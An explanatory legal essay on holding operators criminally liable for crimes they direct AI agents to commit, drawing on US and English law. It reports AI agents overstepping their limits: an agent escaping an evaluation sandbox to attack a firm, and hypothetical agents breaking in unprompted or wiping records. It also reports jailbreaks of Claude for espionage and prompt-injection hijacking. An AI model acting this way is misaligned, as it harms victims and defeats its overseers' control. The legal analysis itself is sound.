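# Holding people responsible for the malicious purposes they give to AI agents

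## What does it mean to give an AI agent a malicious purpose?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions and using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The person or group that deploys an agent and sets its goal is its operator. Most operators want something lawful, such as a working piece of software or a holiday booking. Others want to steal a rival's database or a pensioner's savings, and they can give an agent that goal in a sentence and leave the rest to the agent. They may never choose the method, see the victim's computer or learn the victim's name. Criminal law developed around people who committed crimes themselves or got other people to commit them. Lawyers, computer scientists and philosophers disagree about how well it fits someone who supplied only the purpose.

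A purpose is malicious when the operator wants a harmful result, or wants the agent to use criminal means to achieve some other result. Harm that the operator never wanted is accidental, however bad the damage. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between intentional and unintentional harm in *Who Owns This Agent?*. Their distinction depends only on intent, so an operator who did not intend the harm may still be responsible for it.

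### How an agent works

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which the model plans how to make progress on the task, the agent acts through its tools, and the outcome goes back to the model as new input. Software around the model, which they call the harness, turns the model's text into actions such as a click or a database query, and turns the results back into text. The harness can also pause the loop so that a person can approve the next action.

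Definitions of "agent" vary. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) defines an agent as a system in which a language model determines the actions, their order and their number while the system is running. One task may take a handful of steps and another thousands, and what the agent finds early on affects what it does later, so an operator cannot list in advance everything it will do. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for four properties when selecting 30 widely used agents: little human oversight, the capacity to break a broad objective such as "make money" into smaller goals, the power to change things outside the conversation, and the ability to cope with vague instructions. They also note a difference that matters a good deal in law. An agent can break into a website directly, whereas a chatbot often does harm through a person who acts on its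 output, for instance by running malicious code it wrote.

Words such as "plan" and "choose" are shorthand here. When Reid and colleagues write that an agent plans, they mean that it produces outputs people would associate with planning if a human had produced them. They don't attribute human-like intent or moral agency to the software, so the malice in a malicious purpose belongs to a person.

### From ChaosGPT to real intrusions

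In April 2023, a user of Auto-GPT, an open-source agent program released about a week earlier, set up an agent called ChaosGPT. Its goals included the destruction of humanity, world domination and immortality, making it an early public attempt to give an agent an openly malicious purpose. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* identified the underlying model as OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

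The user ran ChaosGPT in "continuous" mode, in which the loop repeats until the task is complete. According to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'*, it searched the web for the most destructive weapons, found an article about the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear device, and planned to tweet about it to attract followers. It also started a second agent to research weapons. That agent replied that it was focused only on peace, and ChaosGPT tried and failed to trick it into ignoring its programming. When Vice reported the story, ChaosGPT's only effect on the world had been two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

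The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* attributed the failure to a lack of both intelligence and means, and warned that once AI systems can cause severe harm, it takes only one person to ask them to. As legal evidence, the goals clearly show what the user asked for, but they are weak evidence of what the user wanted, which may have been only an entertaining video.

People have already used AI agents to carry out real intrusions. The AI company Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent, Claude Code, in an espionage campaign against about thirty targets. Krook (2026) describes the stages of the campaign in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*. The hackers got round the model's safeguards and built a framework for the attack. They then had Claude analyse the targets' systems, test for weaknesses, extract data and document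 what it had taken. Claude did most of the work without human direction, and the campaign succeeded against a small number of targets. In another case that Chocron and colleagues cite, a lone operator combined Claude Code with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to compromise several Mexican government bodies.

### How a purpose reaches an agent

The operator's goal is only one influence on what an agent does. Others come from different people at different times, and responsibility for a harm can depend on which influence produced it.

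Training is the earliest point at which an agent can be given a purpose. The developer, the company or group that trains the underlying model, adjusts it until its outputs fit the developer's aims, so the model has some tendencies before any operator gives it instructions. Anthropic uses a long document, *Claude's Constitution*, that states the values it wants its Claude models to have. Askell and Carlsmith write in it that the document "directly shapes Claude's behavior", and they accept that the behaviour may not always match it.

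The provider's rules come next. The provider is the company that hosts the model and logs the agent's calls to it, and is often the developer too. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, assigns each instruction a level of authority, and higher levels override lower ones. The highest level consists of "root" rules, which nobody can override in a conversation. Most prohibit things such as contributing to catastrophic risks, causing direct physical harm to people and breaking the law. The remaining levels, in descending order, are other rules that OpenAI sets, instructions from customers who build software on its models, instructions from the end user, and defaults on matters such as style.

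A provider has rules for its customers as well as for its model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the Model Spec covers the model's behaviour, while usage policies cover how people should use the company's products. A criminal operator may break the usage policies even when the model fails to refuse.

The operator's own instructions usually come in two parts. Standing instructions apply to every job and set out the agent's role, tools and limits, such as "You do market research for our company and may spend £200 a day." The task prompt describes the particular job. Companies use different names for the people who write these instructions. OpenAI calls a customer who builds on its models a "developer", Anthropic calls them an "operator", and both call the person using the finished product a "user". For the purposes of criminal responsibility, the operator is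 whoever deploys the agent and sets its goal, whatever the company calls them.

Finally, the agent reads text in web pages, emails and the output of its tools as it works. Under the Model Spec, this text has no authority unless a higher-level instruction grants it some. An agent that reads "send me your files" on a website should treat the sentence as information about the website. The application labels each message by its source, and the developer trains the model to decide how much authority a message has based on its label. That training is imperfect, so a third party can sometimes redirect an agent by planting instructions in text it reads. Specialists call this form of hijacking prompt injection.

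OpenAI presents the Model Spec as a target that its models do not yet fully meet. Training may lag behind the document, miss rare situations, or teach a model to answer correctly in tests for reasons that don't hold elsewhere. Under the Model Spec, a model should refuse an operator who openly asks for a crime, but the operator can try a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards. Krook gives the old example of asking a chatbot to pretend to be a robber who is helping a thief. Developers have since dealt with that trick, but researchers keep finding new ones. An operator can also lie about the job, or run an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and use without the developer's servers or logs.

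### The other people involved

The victim, who may be an individual, a company or a public body, usually sees the harm but not who initiated it. The provider has a record of the account and the model calls but cannot see what the agent did elsewhere.

An agent with access to a payment card can also hire people. Krook calls them "taskers" and points to RentAHuman, a website where agents advertise jobs for humans. In February 2026, one agent advertised for somebody to meet its user at a door in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi. An agent could also hire people to help with a crime. In Krook's example, an agent working towards a terrorist attack has different people buy fertiliser, buy a backpack, rent storage space, and buy tickets to a sporting event. Each errand is lawful, and a person who knows of only one has no reason to suspect the wider plan.

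The agent itself cannot be a defendant. As Krook explains, the law treats it as software or property, without legal personhood.

### Four versions of one theft

Suppose a sales director, the operator, wants to win customers from a rival firm and deploys an agent with a browser, a command line and an email account.

| Case | What the operator asked for | What the agent did | Who wanted the theft |
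|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Get into their system and copy the customer list." | It broke in and copied the list. | The operator |
| B | The same as in Case A | It copied the list, then wiped the rival's order records. The rival could not ship goods for two weeks. | The operator, who had not ordered the damage |
| C | "Find out what their customers want." | It broke into the customer database and based its answer on what it found. | Nobody |
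| D | The same as in Case C | It read a web page where a third party had hidden instructions, followed them, and sent that party the list. | The third party |

Depending on the country, a prosecutor might charge what people call "theft" as unauthorised access to a computer or as the taking of a trade secret.

The Mexican intrusions resemble Case A. The 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, resembles Case C. Chocron and colleagues recount that an OpenAI agent escaped from the closed environment of an evaluation and attacked an outside firm. Krook imagines a more everyday version, in which a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and later finds that it has set up an illegal pyramid scheme.

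These cases can look much the same to the rival. Its technicians find a break-in and signs that somebody copied the customer list, but its computers may hold no evidence of whether the operator ordered the theft, failed to foresee it, or was tricked.

### Guilt, liability and blame

Criminal law gives great weight to that difference. In *Mens Rea*, a study of United States federal law, Foster (2021) explains that a crime generally requires a forbidden act (*actus reus*) and a guilty state of mind (*mens rea*) sufficient to warrant punishment. The required state of mind varies with the offence. It may be intention, which means aiming at the result, or knowledge of the relevant facts. For some crimes, it is enough to be reckless, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk of a harmful result.

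An ordinary burglar both commits the break-in and intends it. In Case A the operator has the intention, but software carried out the break-in, so a court needs some way to treat the agent's conduct as the operator's. Case C has the opposite problem, because the agent broke in but its operator had no criminal aim. Krook holds the user liable in a situation like Case A but not in one like Case C, where the user lacks intent. That conclusion about Case C is too quick for offences where recklessness is enough, because an operator might know that an agent tends to break into things and run it anyway. In Case B a court must consider the theft and the damage separately. In Case D the hijacker has the criminal intention, but the agent is somebody else's.

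The prosecution must also prove the act, the state of mind and the defendant's identity as the perpetrator beyond reasonable doubt, as eCampusOntario's *Criminal Liability* explains. The textbook compares this standard to 95 per cent certainty as a teaching aid, but courts don't apply that number. When an AI agent is involved, identity can be the hardest of the three to prove.

The University of Texas at Austin's *Differences between Civil and Criminal Trials* describes a civil case as a claim between private parties, usually for compensation, and a criminal case as a government prosecution for an offence against society. In a civil case, the claimant needs only to show that the claim is more likely true than not. After one break-in, the state can prosecute the operator and the rival can sue for its losses. In Case C, a civil claim that the operator set up the agent carelessly might succeed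 where a prosecution would fail.

Being liable is also different from being to blame. A person is liable when the law can punish them or make them pay, and to blame when they deserve moral criticism for what they did. The two often go together, but a person can be one without the other. For a limited class of "strict liability" offences, the defendant's state of mind is irrelevant. The Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* gives explosives and toxic substances as typical subjects, on the grounds that anyone who handles such things should expect regulation. A careful company can therefore commit such an offence without deserving much criticism. Civil law likewise often makes an employer pay for an employee's mistake. By contrast, an operator in Case A who uses a false name is fully to blame but escapes liability for as long as nobody can identify them.

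Some philosophers argue that autonomous machines can cause harm for which nobody meets the conditions for blame, a problem they call the responsibility gap. This argument is most plausible in Case C, where no one wanted the break-in. It is less plausible in Case A, because the operator wanted the list stolen and told the agent to steal it.

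## Is someone who orders a crime from an AI agent guilty of it?

In Case A, the sales director told an agent to break into a rival's system and copy the customer list, and the agent did. Lawyers who have written about such orders generally regard the person who gave them as guilty. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide for practising lawyers, describes the analysis of a user's liability as "essentially unchanged by the involvement of AI", and Krook calls the case straightforward. It is harder to explain how someone who never touched the rival's computer committed a crime that consists of getting into it. The explanation affects which offences cover the director, and whether the director is guilty of anything if the agent fails.

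### Case A under two computer crime laws

The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), codified at 18 U.S.C. § 1030, *Fraud and related activity in connection with computers*. The offence that best fits a stolen customer list requires that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer, lacked authorisation or exceeded it, and obtained information as a result. The computer must also be "protected", which in practice covers almost any computer connected to the internet. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that a company suing under the Act must also show at least $5,000 of losses within a year. A prosecutor does not have to show that loss. For a first offender, the maximum sentence rises from one year to five if the motive was commercial advantage, as the sales director's was.

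Most of the elements are easy to establish in Case A. The customer list is information, the rival's server is a protected computer, and nobody at the rival agreed to let the director in. The order to "get into their system" also suggests intention. Access is the difficult element, because the agent connected to the server rather than the director.

A federal appeal court considered access by AI agents on 4 August 2026, in a case that Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes as raising a question without precedent. Amazon had sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an agent that can shop on Amazon for its users. In March a district judge sided with Amazon. The JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, explains that she distinguished the shopper's consent from Amazon's, and concluded that Perplexity lost its right of access when Amazon withdrew permission. The Ninth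 Circuit, the appeal court for California and other western states, reversed her decision. It reasoned that the CFAA "contemplates access by a person" and that the agent is "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes" (quoted by the law firm Ballard Spahr, 2026). It was therefore the shopper who had accessed Amazon's computers, with the agent's help.

The ruling protected a company, but its reasoning counts against the operator in Case A. If a shopper accesses Amazon by sending an agent there, the director accesses the rival's server by sending an agent to steal from it. However, Cooley points out that the court was deciding only whether Amazon was likely to win a civil claim, and that it relied on how this particular agent worked. The agent took screenshots on the shopper's computer and sent them to Perplexity, whose servers sent back instructions, so every message to Amazon came from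 the shopper's computer. The judges left open whether a company accesses a website when its agent is more autonomous or its servers contact the site directly. Some agents run entirely on a company's servers, and their operators could argue that only the company accessed the target. But a finding that the company accessed it would not by itself clear the operator.

The US government already treats people who order crimes from AI agents as offenders. President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, tells the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, including by "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data or information". An executive order can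 set prosecutors' priorities but cannot widen a statute, so a court could still interpret "access" more narrowly.

*AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the CFAA to "AI agent operators". The bill comes out of a debate about break-ins that nobody ordered, so it need not mean that the present Act misses the sales director. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes lawmakers and lawyers looking for ways to hold AI companies liable when their agents escape and hack on their own. Alston & Bird (2026), another law firm, considers it certain that a person who knowingly exploits a flaw to enter another organisation's systems commits a crime under the CFAA, but finds the position more complex when an autonomous agent does it unprompted.

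The wording of Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 suits AI agents better. Under section 1, a person is guilty who "causes a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access" to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The prosecution does not have to prove that the director personally accessed anything. By pressing Enter, the director caused a laptop to send a message, the provider's computers to run a model, and the rival's server to send out the list, all of which are functions performed by a computer.

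The director also intended the agent to reach the list and knew that the rival had not agreed. Under the Act, the intention need not concern any particular program, data or computer. An operator who types "find a competitor with weak security and take its customer list" therefore has the required intention even without knowing the victim's name. A later amendment extended the offence to people who intend "to enable any such access to be secured". If a court decided that the agent, not the director, had secured the access, the director would still have intended to enable it.

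The wording of the British offence does not require successful access. On a literal reading, the director is guilty as soon as they make a computer perform a function with the intention of gaining access, even if the rival's defences block the attempt or the model refuses the order. A court might still hesitate to convict over a refused prompt.

### Tool or innocent agent

Lawyers can attribute the break-in to the director in two ways. They can treat the AI agent as a tool, like a crowbar or a computer virus, in which case the director committed the crime personally. Or they can treat it as an "innocent agent", the legal term for someone who carries out a crime for another person without the guilty state of mind. The law then treats that other person, here the director, as the one who committed the crime.

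The doctrine of innocent agency is centuries old. Krook recounts the sixteenth-century case of Saunders and Archer, in which a husband gave his wife a poisoned apple and she, not knowing it was poisoned, gave it to their child. The child died, and the husband was guilty of murder. A modern English example is *R v Cogan and Leak* (1975). Leak got his friend Cogan to have intercourse with Leak's wife, who did not consent, though Cogan believed she did. Krook writes that Cogan was not charged, but a jury convicted both men. The Court of Appeal quashed Cogan's conviction because of his mistaken belief and upheld Leak's for procuring the rape. The judges added that prosecutors could have charged Leak as the principal offender, since he had used Cogan as the means of committing the crime.

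An AI agent also carries out a crime without a guilty mind, but the wording of the legislation makes the doctrine hard to apply to one. The Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have drawn on, holds defendants accountable when they cause "an innocent or irresponsible person" to engage in criminal conduct. Section 25 of the German Criminal Code covers anyone who commits an offence personally or "through another", and German lawyers generally take the other to be a human being. Article 25(3)(a) of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court (ICC), covers a defendant who commits a crime "through another person, regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible". An AI agent is not a person in law, so on an ordinary reading it falls outside all three. Courts are also wary of stretching criminal statutes, because people should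 be able to tell in advance what is a crime.

Treating the AI agent as a tool avoids this objection, because nobody has to show that a tool is a person. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, prefers this approach for that reason. Several scholars have compared AI systems to innocent agents, but Coco replies that an AI system "is an instrument" rather than something merely used like one, so the human who uses it is a direct perpetrator. The German and American texts allow the same answer, because both also cover people who commit an offence by their own conduct.

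American federal law also punishes as a principal anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be a federal offence if they or another had performed it directly (18 U.S.C. 2(b)). The provision does not specify who or what must perform the act, so it helps when an agent runs entirely on somebody else's servers. The director would have committed a crime by entering the rival's server in person, so wilfully causing the entry should be enough.

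It is hard to argue that the agent's choices relieved the director of responsibility, even though the agent, unlike a crowbar, can plan. The agent chose which weakness to exploit, and the director may not have understood the method. Another person's choice can interrupt responsibility for a result. In *R v Kennedy* (2007), the House of Lords held that a man who supplied heroin had not caused the death of a user who freely injected it, because the law treats an informed adult as responsible for their own decisions. The law does not treat software that way, because software lacks legal personality. For the same reason, the AI cannot be an innocent agent.

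The director is also not being punished for somebody else's decision, as an employer might be in a civil case. An article on the legal website Mondaq explains that American courts object to imprisoning people for acts they did not direct, aid or know about. Its main example is a hospital whose billing agent, told to maximise income and obey the law, starts overcharging the government. No human at the hospital knowingly committed fraud, whereas in Case A a human gave the order.

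Treating an AI agent as its operator's tool does not work equally well for every offence. In *Thornton v Mitchell* (1940), a bus conductor gave signals to a driver who was reversing, and the bus hit two pedestrians. The driver had not been careless, and the conductor could not be guilty of careless driving because he was not driving. An operator who sends out a self-driving car could likewise argue that they were not driving. The outcome depends largely on the verb in the statute. "Causes" easily covers an operator who acts through an AI agent, "accesses" needs some interpretation, and "drives" may not cover the operator at all.

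### International crimes

Coco examines who is responsible when people use AI to commit war crimes, crimes against humanity or genocide. In one of his scenarios, a cyberwarfare specialist alters the training data of an enemy's targeting system so that it mistakes hospitals and refugee shelters for military targets. The enemy deploys the system without knowing about the change, and it strikes civilians, as the specialist intended. If altering the data counts as an "attack", Coco would treat the specialist as a direct perpetrator, like someone who pulls a trigger. Because the soldiers who unwittingly launch the weapon are people, a prosecutor could also argue that the specialist committed the crime through them. Coco accepts that the choice between these two arguments has little practical effect, because the specialist counts as a perpetrator either way.

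Intent matters more under the Rome Statute than in many national courts, because the Statute generally requires intent and knowledge, and recklessness is generally not enough. This requirement doesn't prevent the conviction of someone who deliberately uses AI to kill civilians, but it makes it much harder to convict a general who merely accepts the risk that a weapon will misidentify civilians.

The other forms of liability are less useful against someone who acts alone with a machine, because they require other people. Joint perpetration needs a common plan. Coco imagines a data analyst who hides a targeting system's errors, an engineer who overrides its safeguards and a general who authorises the strike. If all three intended the crime, each can be a joint perpetrator, but the weapon cannot. Some scholars hope to use an extended version of "joint criminal enterprise", a doctrine from the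 tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. It holds members of a criminal plan responsible for further crimes that the plan foreseeably led to. Coco is unpersuaded, because somebody must still commit the further crime and a machine cannot.

Aiding and abetting raises the same difficulty. In another of Coco's scenarios, an intelligence officer oversees a system that flags people by ethnicity and religion, and the government uses the results to detain them. The officer may have aided a crime because human officials carried out the detentions. If a fully autonomous system had done everything, no one else would have committed a crime for the officer to aid. For a commander who acts alone and orders an autonomous weapon to carry out a massacre, perpetration is the only remaining basis for liability, though it should be enough.

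### Conspiracy, solicitation and attempt

Krook suggests that a user who merely ordered the crime would be liable "as an accessory before the fact or for conspiracy", but neither label fits well. An accessory helps or encourages a crime that somebody else commits, and on Krook's own account an AI agent cannot commit one. It makes more sense to say that the user committed the crime with a tool.

A conspiracy is an agreement to commit a crime. Under the English Criminal Law Act 1977, the agreement must be with "any other person or persons", and there is no conspiracy if the only other party is a child below the age of criminal responsibility. Software seems even less likely to qualify. American federal law requires "two or more persons", and federal courts have held that a defendant cannot conspire with a government informer alone, since the informer never truly agrees. Under the Model Penal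 Code, only the defendant has to agree, so a defendant can be guilty of conspiring with someone who was pretending, but the other party still has to be a person.

In England, two colleagues who agree to hack a rival are guilty of conspiracy before they do anything to carry out the plan. A director who spends a week refining the same plan with only an AI agent is not, because conspiracy requires an agreement with another person. Legislators punish agreements early partly because groups can do more than individuals and are less likely to back down. An agent can give one person much of a group's capability, so the reasons for the offence may apply to the director even though its wording does not.

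Operators who agree with each other to commit a crime using an agent can still be conspirators, even if the crime never happens. Krook cites *R v Jackson* (1985), in which the defendants agreed to shoot a friend in the leg if a court convicted him of burglary, hoping that he would get a lighter sentence. They were guilty of conspiring to pervert the course of justice, although the plan depended on a conviction that might not have happened.

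Solicitation, the crime of asking someone to commit an offence, has a similar limit. The Model Penal Code defines it as commanding, encouraging or requesting "another person" to commit a crime. The federal solicitation statute is narrower and covers only felonies that involve physical force, so it would not apply even to someone who asked a human to hack a server. England replaced its offence of incitement with the Serious Crime Act 2007, which covers acts capable of encouraging or assisting an offence. The Act sometimes lets prosecutors rely on the defendant's guilty mind when the one who would do the act has none. It therefore fits AI agents better, but a court would still have to accept that encouraging software can amount to encouraging an offence.

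A person can attempt a crime alone, so attempt is the natural charge when an order to an AI agent fails. The CFAA covers people who try to break into a computer as well as those who succeed, according to the summary of the current text in PolicyRisk's *Fraud and Related Activity in Connection with Computers*. Not every failed plan is an attempt, however. In England the defendant must have done something "more than merely preparatory", and the Model Penal Code requires a "substantial step" towards the crime.

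Asking a human accomplice to commit a crime usually falls short of an attempt, because the accomplice still has to decide whether to go ahead. But an operator who starts an AI agent may have nothing left to do. The Model Penal Code lists soliciting an innocent agent to carry out part of the crime as an example of what may be a substantial step, and starting a capable AI agent is a close parallel.

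If the director gives the agent the address of the rival's server and some stolen passwords, but the rival's security software blocks every login, that should count as an attempt under either test. The case is less certain if the model refuses immediately. A prosecutor could argue that the director had already taken their own last step in the plan, and the defence could reply that nothing had begun. A director who only asked a chatbot how break-ins work has done much less. ChaosGPT's user would be safe from a charge of attempt, because a few web searches and two tweets are far from destroying humanity.

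If the rival had deleted the customer list a week earlier, English law would still allow a conviction for attempting to take it, because impossibility is no defence to an attempt. An operator who has second thoughts and shuts the agent down has a defence under the Model Penal Code if the change of heart was voluntary and complete, but has none under English law once the attempt has begun.

### People the agent hires

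Innocent agency fits much better when an AI agent hires humans, because humans are legal persons. A worker who runs one of the lawful errands in Krook's terrorism example without knowing its purpose has no guilty state of mind. The operator who wanted the crime is in much the same position as Leak, even though software recruited the worker. Krook quotes the legal scholar Glanville Williams, who compared the innocent worker to a "puppet" and treated the person who set the puppet moving as the perpetrator.

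A worker who knows the purpose of an errand may also be guilty. In *Johnson v Youden* (1950), Lord Goddard held that a helper must know at least "the essential matters" that make up the offence. Krook gives the example of someone hired to train a bank robber. The trainer may be liable if the agent mentions that "their human" plans a robbery, but not if the trainer does not know about the plan. Knowledge alone is not enough under American federal law, where, according to Just Security, aiding and abetting requires an act that furthers the crime and the purpose of seeing it succeed.

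Some workers will suspect a crime and decide not to ask. The law can treat people as knowing a fact if they strongly suspect it and deliberately avoid confirming it, which is called wilful blindness. A worker who accepts ten times the usual fee to collect an unmarked package at night for an unnamed client is taking a legal risk, unlike one who buys a backpack for a stranger at the normal rate.

Once a worker knowingly takes part, there is a human offender whom the operator can encourage or assist, so the ordinary law on accessories applies again. The operator and the worker might also be conspirators, with the agent as their go-between. Conspiracy would be difficult to prove if the operator had no idea that the agent was recruiting people, because the operator could not have agreed with someone whose involvement they had never considered.

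Krook proposes strict liability for users and hired workers where the risks of AI agents are common knowledge. This is hard to justify for the workers, because it would make it easier to convict the participant who knew least about the plan. Krook observes that when the user is hidden, the worker may be the only human the police can identify, and the police may have a strong incentive to hold that person responsible.

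### Krook's 20 outcomes

Krook considers five scenarios, mostly under English law. In each, he looks at four possible culprits: the user (who corresponds to the operator), the AI agent, the model's developer, and any human the agent hires. His answers on liability are as follows.

| Scenario | User | AI agent | Developer | Hired human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned agent: the goal is lawful but the agent commits a crime | No | No | No | Depends on knowledge |
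| Criminal user: someone orders a crime, perhaps after a jailbreak | Yes | No | Possibly, for criminal negligence | Depends on knowledge |
| Unknown user: the user's identity and intention are unclear | No | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Group of users: several people instruct the agent | Depends on intent | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Multi-agent mastermind: agents direct other agents | Depends on intent | No | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

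By Krook's count, someone is clearly liable in one of the 20 outcomes. In ten, liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence, and in the other nine no one is liable. Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms* repeated Krook's last figure, saying that nine combinations "produce no liability at all".

These totals don't quite match the tables, which contain one "yes", eight conditional answers, eight plain "no" answers, and three answers about developers that say "unlikely" or "very unlikely". Krook's figures require counting "unlikely" as conditional and "very unlikely" as no liability.

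A larger problem is that five of the eight plain "no" answers are for the AI agent, which can never be liable under current law. Without that column, only three of the 15 remaining entries are a plain "no". These are for the user and the developer of the misaligned agent, and for the unknown user, who avoids liability only because evidence is missing.

The tally also counts participants, while a crime needs only one culprit. A "no" for a worker who ran an innocent errand is correct and leaves no gap in the law. The group and multi-agent scenarios both have a culprit whenever a user intended the crime, and a long chain of agents does not change what that user ordered. The figures also don't reflect how often each scenario occurs, so they cannot show what proportion of crimes would go unpunished. Of the five scenarios, only the misaligned agent, as described, rules out a user who wanted the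 crime.

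## What if the agent does something its operator did not order?

AI agents sometimes commit crimes that their operators did not ask for. In Case B, the sales director ordered the agent to steal a customer list, and it also wiped the rival's order records. In Case C, the director asked what the rival's customers wanted, and the agent broke in to find out. Whether the director is guilty of the crime they did not order depends mainly on what they wanted, knew or suspected when they started the agent, and on which state of mind the offence requires.

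### "By any means"

Suppose the director types "Win over their customers by any means", and the agent breaks into the rival's database. The Model Penal Code ranks four states of mind, and English law uses similar ones with slightly different names.

| State of mind | Meaning | What the prosecution would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Wanting the act or its result | The director wanted a break-in, at least if lawful methods failed |
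| Knowledge | Being practically certain of it | The director was practically certain that the agent would break in |
| Recklessness | Consciously taking an unjustified risk | The director realised that the agent might break in, and ran it without good reason |
| Negligence | Missing a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed | The director should have realised that the agent might break in, even if the thought never occurred to them |

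The words "by any means" are weak evidence of purpose on their own. Taken literally, they include burglary, but managers say such things to staff without wanting anyone to break in. A director could still have a conditional purpose. In *R v Jogee* (2016), UK Supreme Court judges Hughes and Toulson give the example of bank robbers who carry guns and hope not to need them. A jury may still conclude that the robbers intended serious harm to anyone who resisted. Similarly, a director who prefers a lawful method, but means the agent to break in if it cannot find one, intends the break-in.

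The surrounding facts usually matter more than the wording of the instruction. A jury would want to know whether the agent could have got the information lawfully, what tools the director gave it, and what the director had seen it do before. An operator who gives a market research agent a list of stolen passwords very probably intends the agent to use them.

Knowledge is hard to prove the first time an agent breaks in, because few operators could have been practically certain that it would. It is easier to prove after ten runs that all ended in a break-in. Recklessness requires only awareness of a real risk, so a director who had read that the agent sometimes breaks into websites, and ran it unsupervised to save time, could be reckless. Negligence is rarely enough for a serious crime. Krook cites a 1925 English case that reserved criminal negligence for extreme disregard of other people's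 lives and safety. Stealing a customer list does not normally endanger either.

A vague goal may appeal to operators who would rather not know how the agent achieves it, and experiments have found that people cheat more when they can give a machine a goal instead of explicit instructions. American courts could treat such people as wilfully blind. In *Global-Tech v SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that a wilfully blind defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) suggests that the doctrine could cover an organisation that deploys a highly capable agent and deliberately avoids asking how it gets results. A director who switches off the agent's logs after a suspicious first run might meet both requirements. However, wilful blindness substitutes for knowledge, and the CFAA's main access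 offence requires intentional access.

Alston & Bird also suggests that courts may ask whether a break-in was a "sufficiently foreseeable" consequence of a vague goal. That test is closer to negligence than to knowledge, because a reasonable person might foresee something that the person directing the agent did not. Federal prosecutors in the US have a harder task because, according to Johnson, the Department of Justice requires them to be prepared to prove that the defendant was aware, at the time, of the facts that made the access unauthorised.

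### When a crime goes beyond the plan

In Case B the director plainly intended one crime, but the dispute is about a different one. Courts have dealt with similar disputes for centuries. In the poisoned apple case of Saunders and Archer (1573), Archer had advised Saunders to poison his wife and had supplied the poison. Saunders was guilty of murdering the child who ate the apple, because he had meant the apple to kill somebody. The judges did not consider Archer an accessory to that murder, because he had agreed only to the wife's death.

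Saunders was convicted under a rule called transferred malice, which applies only if the harm is of the kind the defendant intended. In *R v Pembliton* (1874), a man threw a stone at some people, missed and broke a window. The court quashed his conviction for malicious damage because he had meant to hurt people and the jury had found that he did not intend to break the window. Similarly, an operator's intention to copy a customer list does not transfer to an agent's destruction of order records.

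In the eighteenth century, the judge Sir Michael Foster proposed a wider rule for people who encourage crimes. In an example that Hughes and Toulson quote, A advises B to rob C, and B kills C during the robbery. Foster considered A an accessory to the murder because the killing was a "probable consequence" of the advice. But if B committed a completely different kind of crime, only B was guilty of it.

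Several American states adopted a version of this rule, known as "natural and probable consequences". Someone who helps with one crime is also guilty of a further crime by their accomplice if a reasonable person would have foreseen it. Courts can use the rule to convict a person of an intentional crime for what amounts to carelessness. The Model Penal Code rejected it, and California abolished it for murder in a 2018 law, though other states have kept versions of it.

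In 2010 the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy applied the rule to AI. In one of his examples, a programmer sends an AI system to rob a bank, and it kills someone who resists. Hallevy argued that the programmer should be liable for the killing as if they had intended it, if it was a natural and probable consequence of the robbery. He would hold a programmer who had planned no crime liable only for an offence of negligence. On this approach, the director in Case B would be guilty of deliberately destroying the records if a reasonable person would have expected the agent to destroy them. Hallevy's approach has the same fault as the original rule, and it also treats the agent as an accomplice, which it cannot be in law.

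English courts moved away from Foster's rule in the nineteenth century. In *R v Collison* (1831), two men went out at night to steal apples, and one of them beat a watchman with a bludgeon. The judge told the jury that the other man was guilty of the attack only if the pair had also agreed to use extreme violence against anyone who tried to catch them.

In 1985 the Privy Council, a court in London that hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries, made conviction much easier. It held in *Chan Wing-siu* that a person who took part in one crime, and foresaw that an accomplice might commit another, was guilty of both. The UK Supreme Court ended that rule in *R v Jogee*. Jogee had shouted encouragement outside a house in Leicester while his friend Hirsi, who was holding a knife, confronted a man in the hallway. Hirsi stabbed the man to death. The trial judge told the jury that Jogee was guilty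 of murder if he took part and realised that Hirsi might use the knife with intent to cause really serious harm. The Supreme Court held that the judge was wrong. According to the UK Supreme Court's press summary (2016), foresight is "simply evidence (albeit sometimes strong evidence)" that a defendant intended to help or encourage the crime.

Krook writes that a user's liability for a larger crime of the same kind depends on whether the user foresaw it as a "possible" outcome, and cites *Chan Wing-siu*. That rule has not been English law since 2016. A jury may now infer from the user's foresight that they intended the larger crime, but does not have to.

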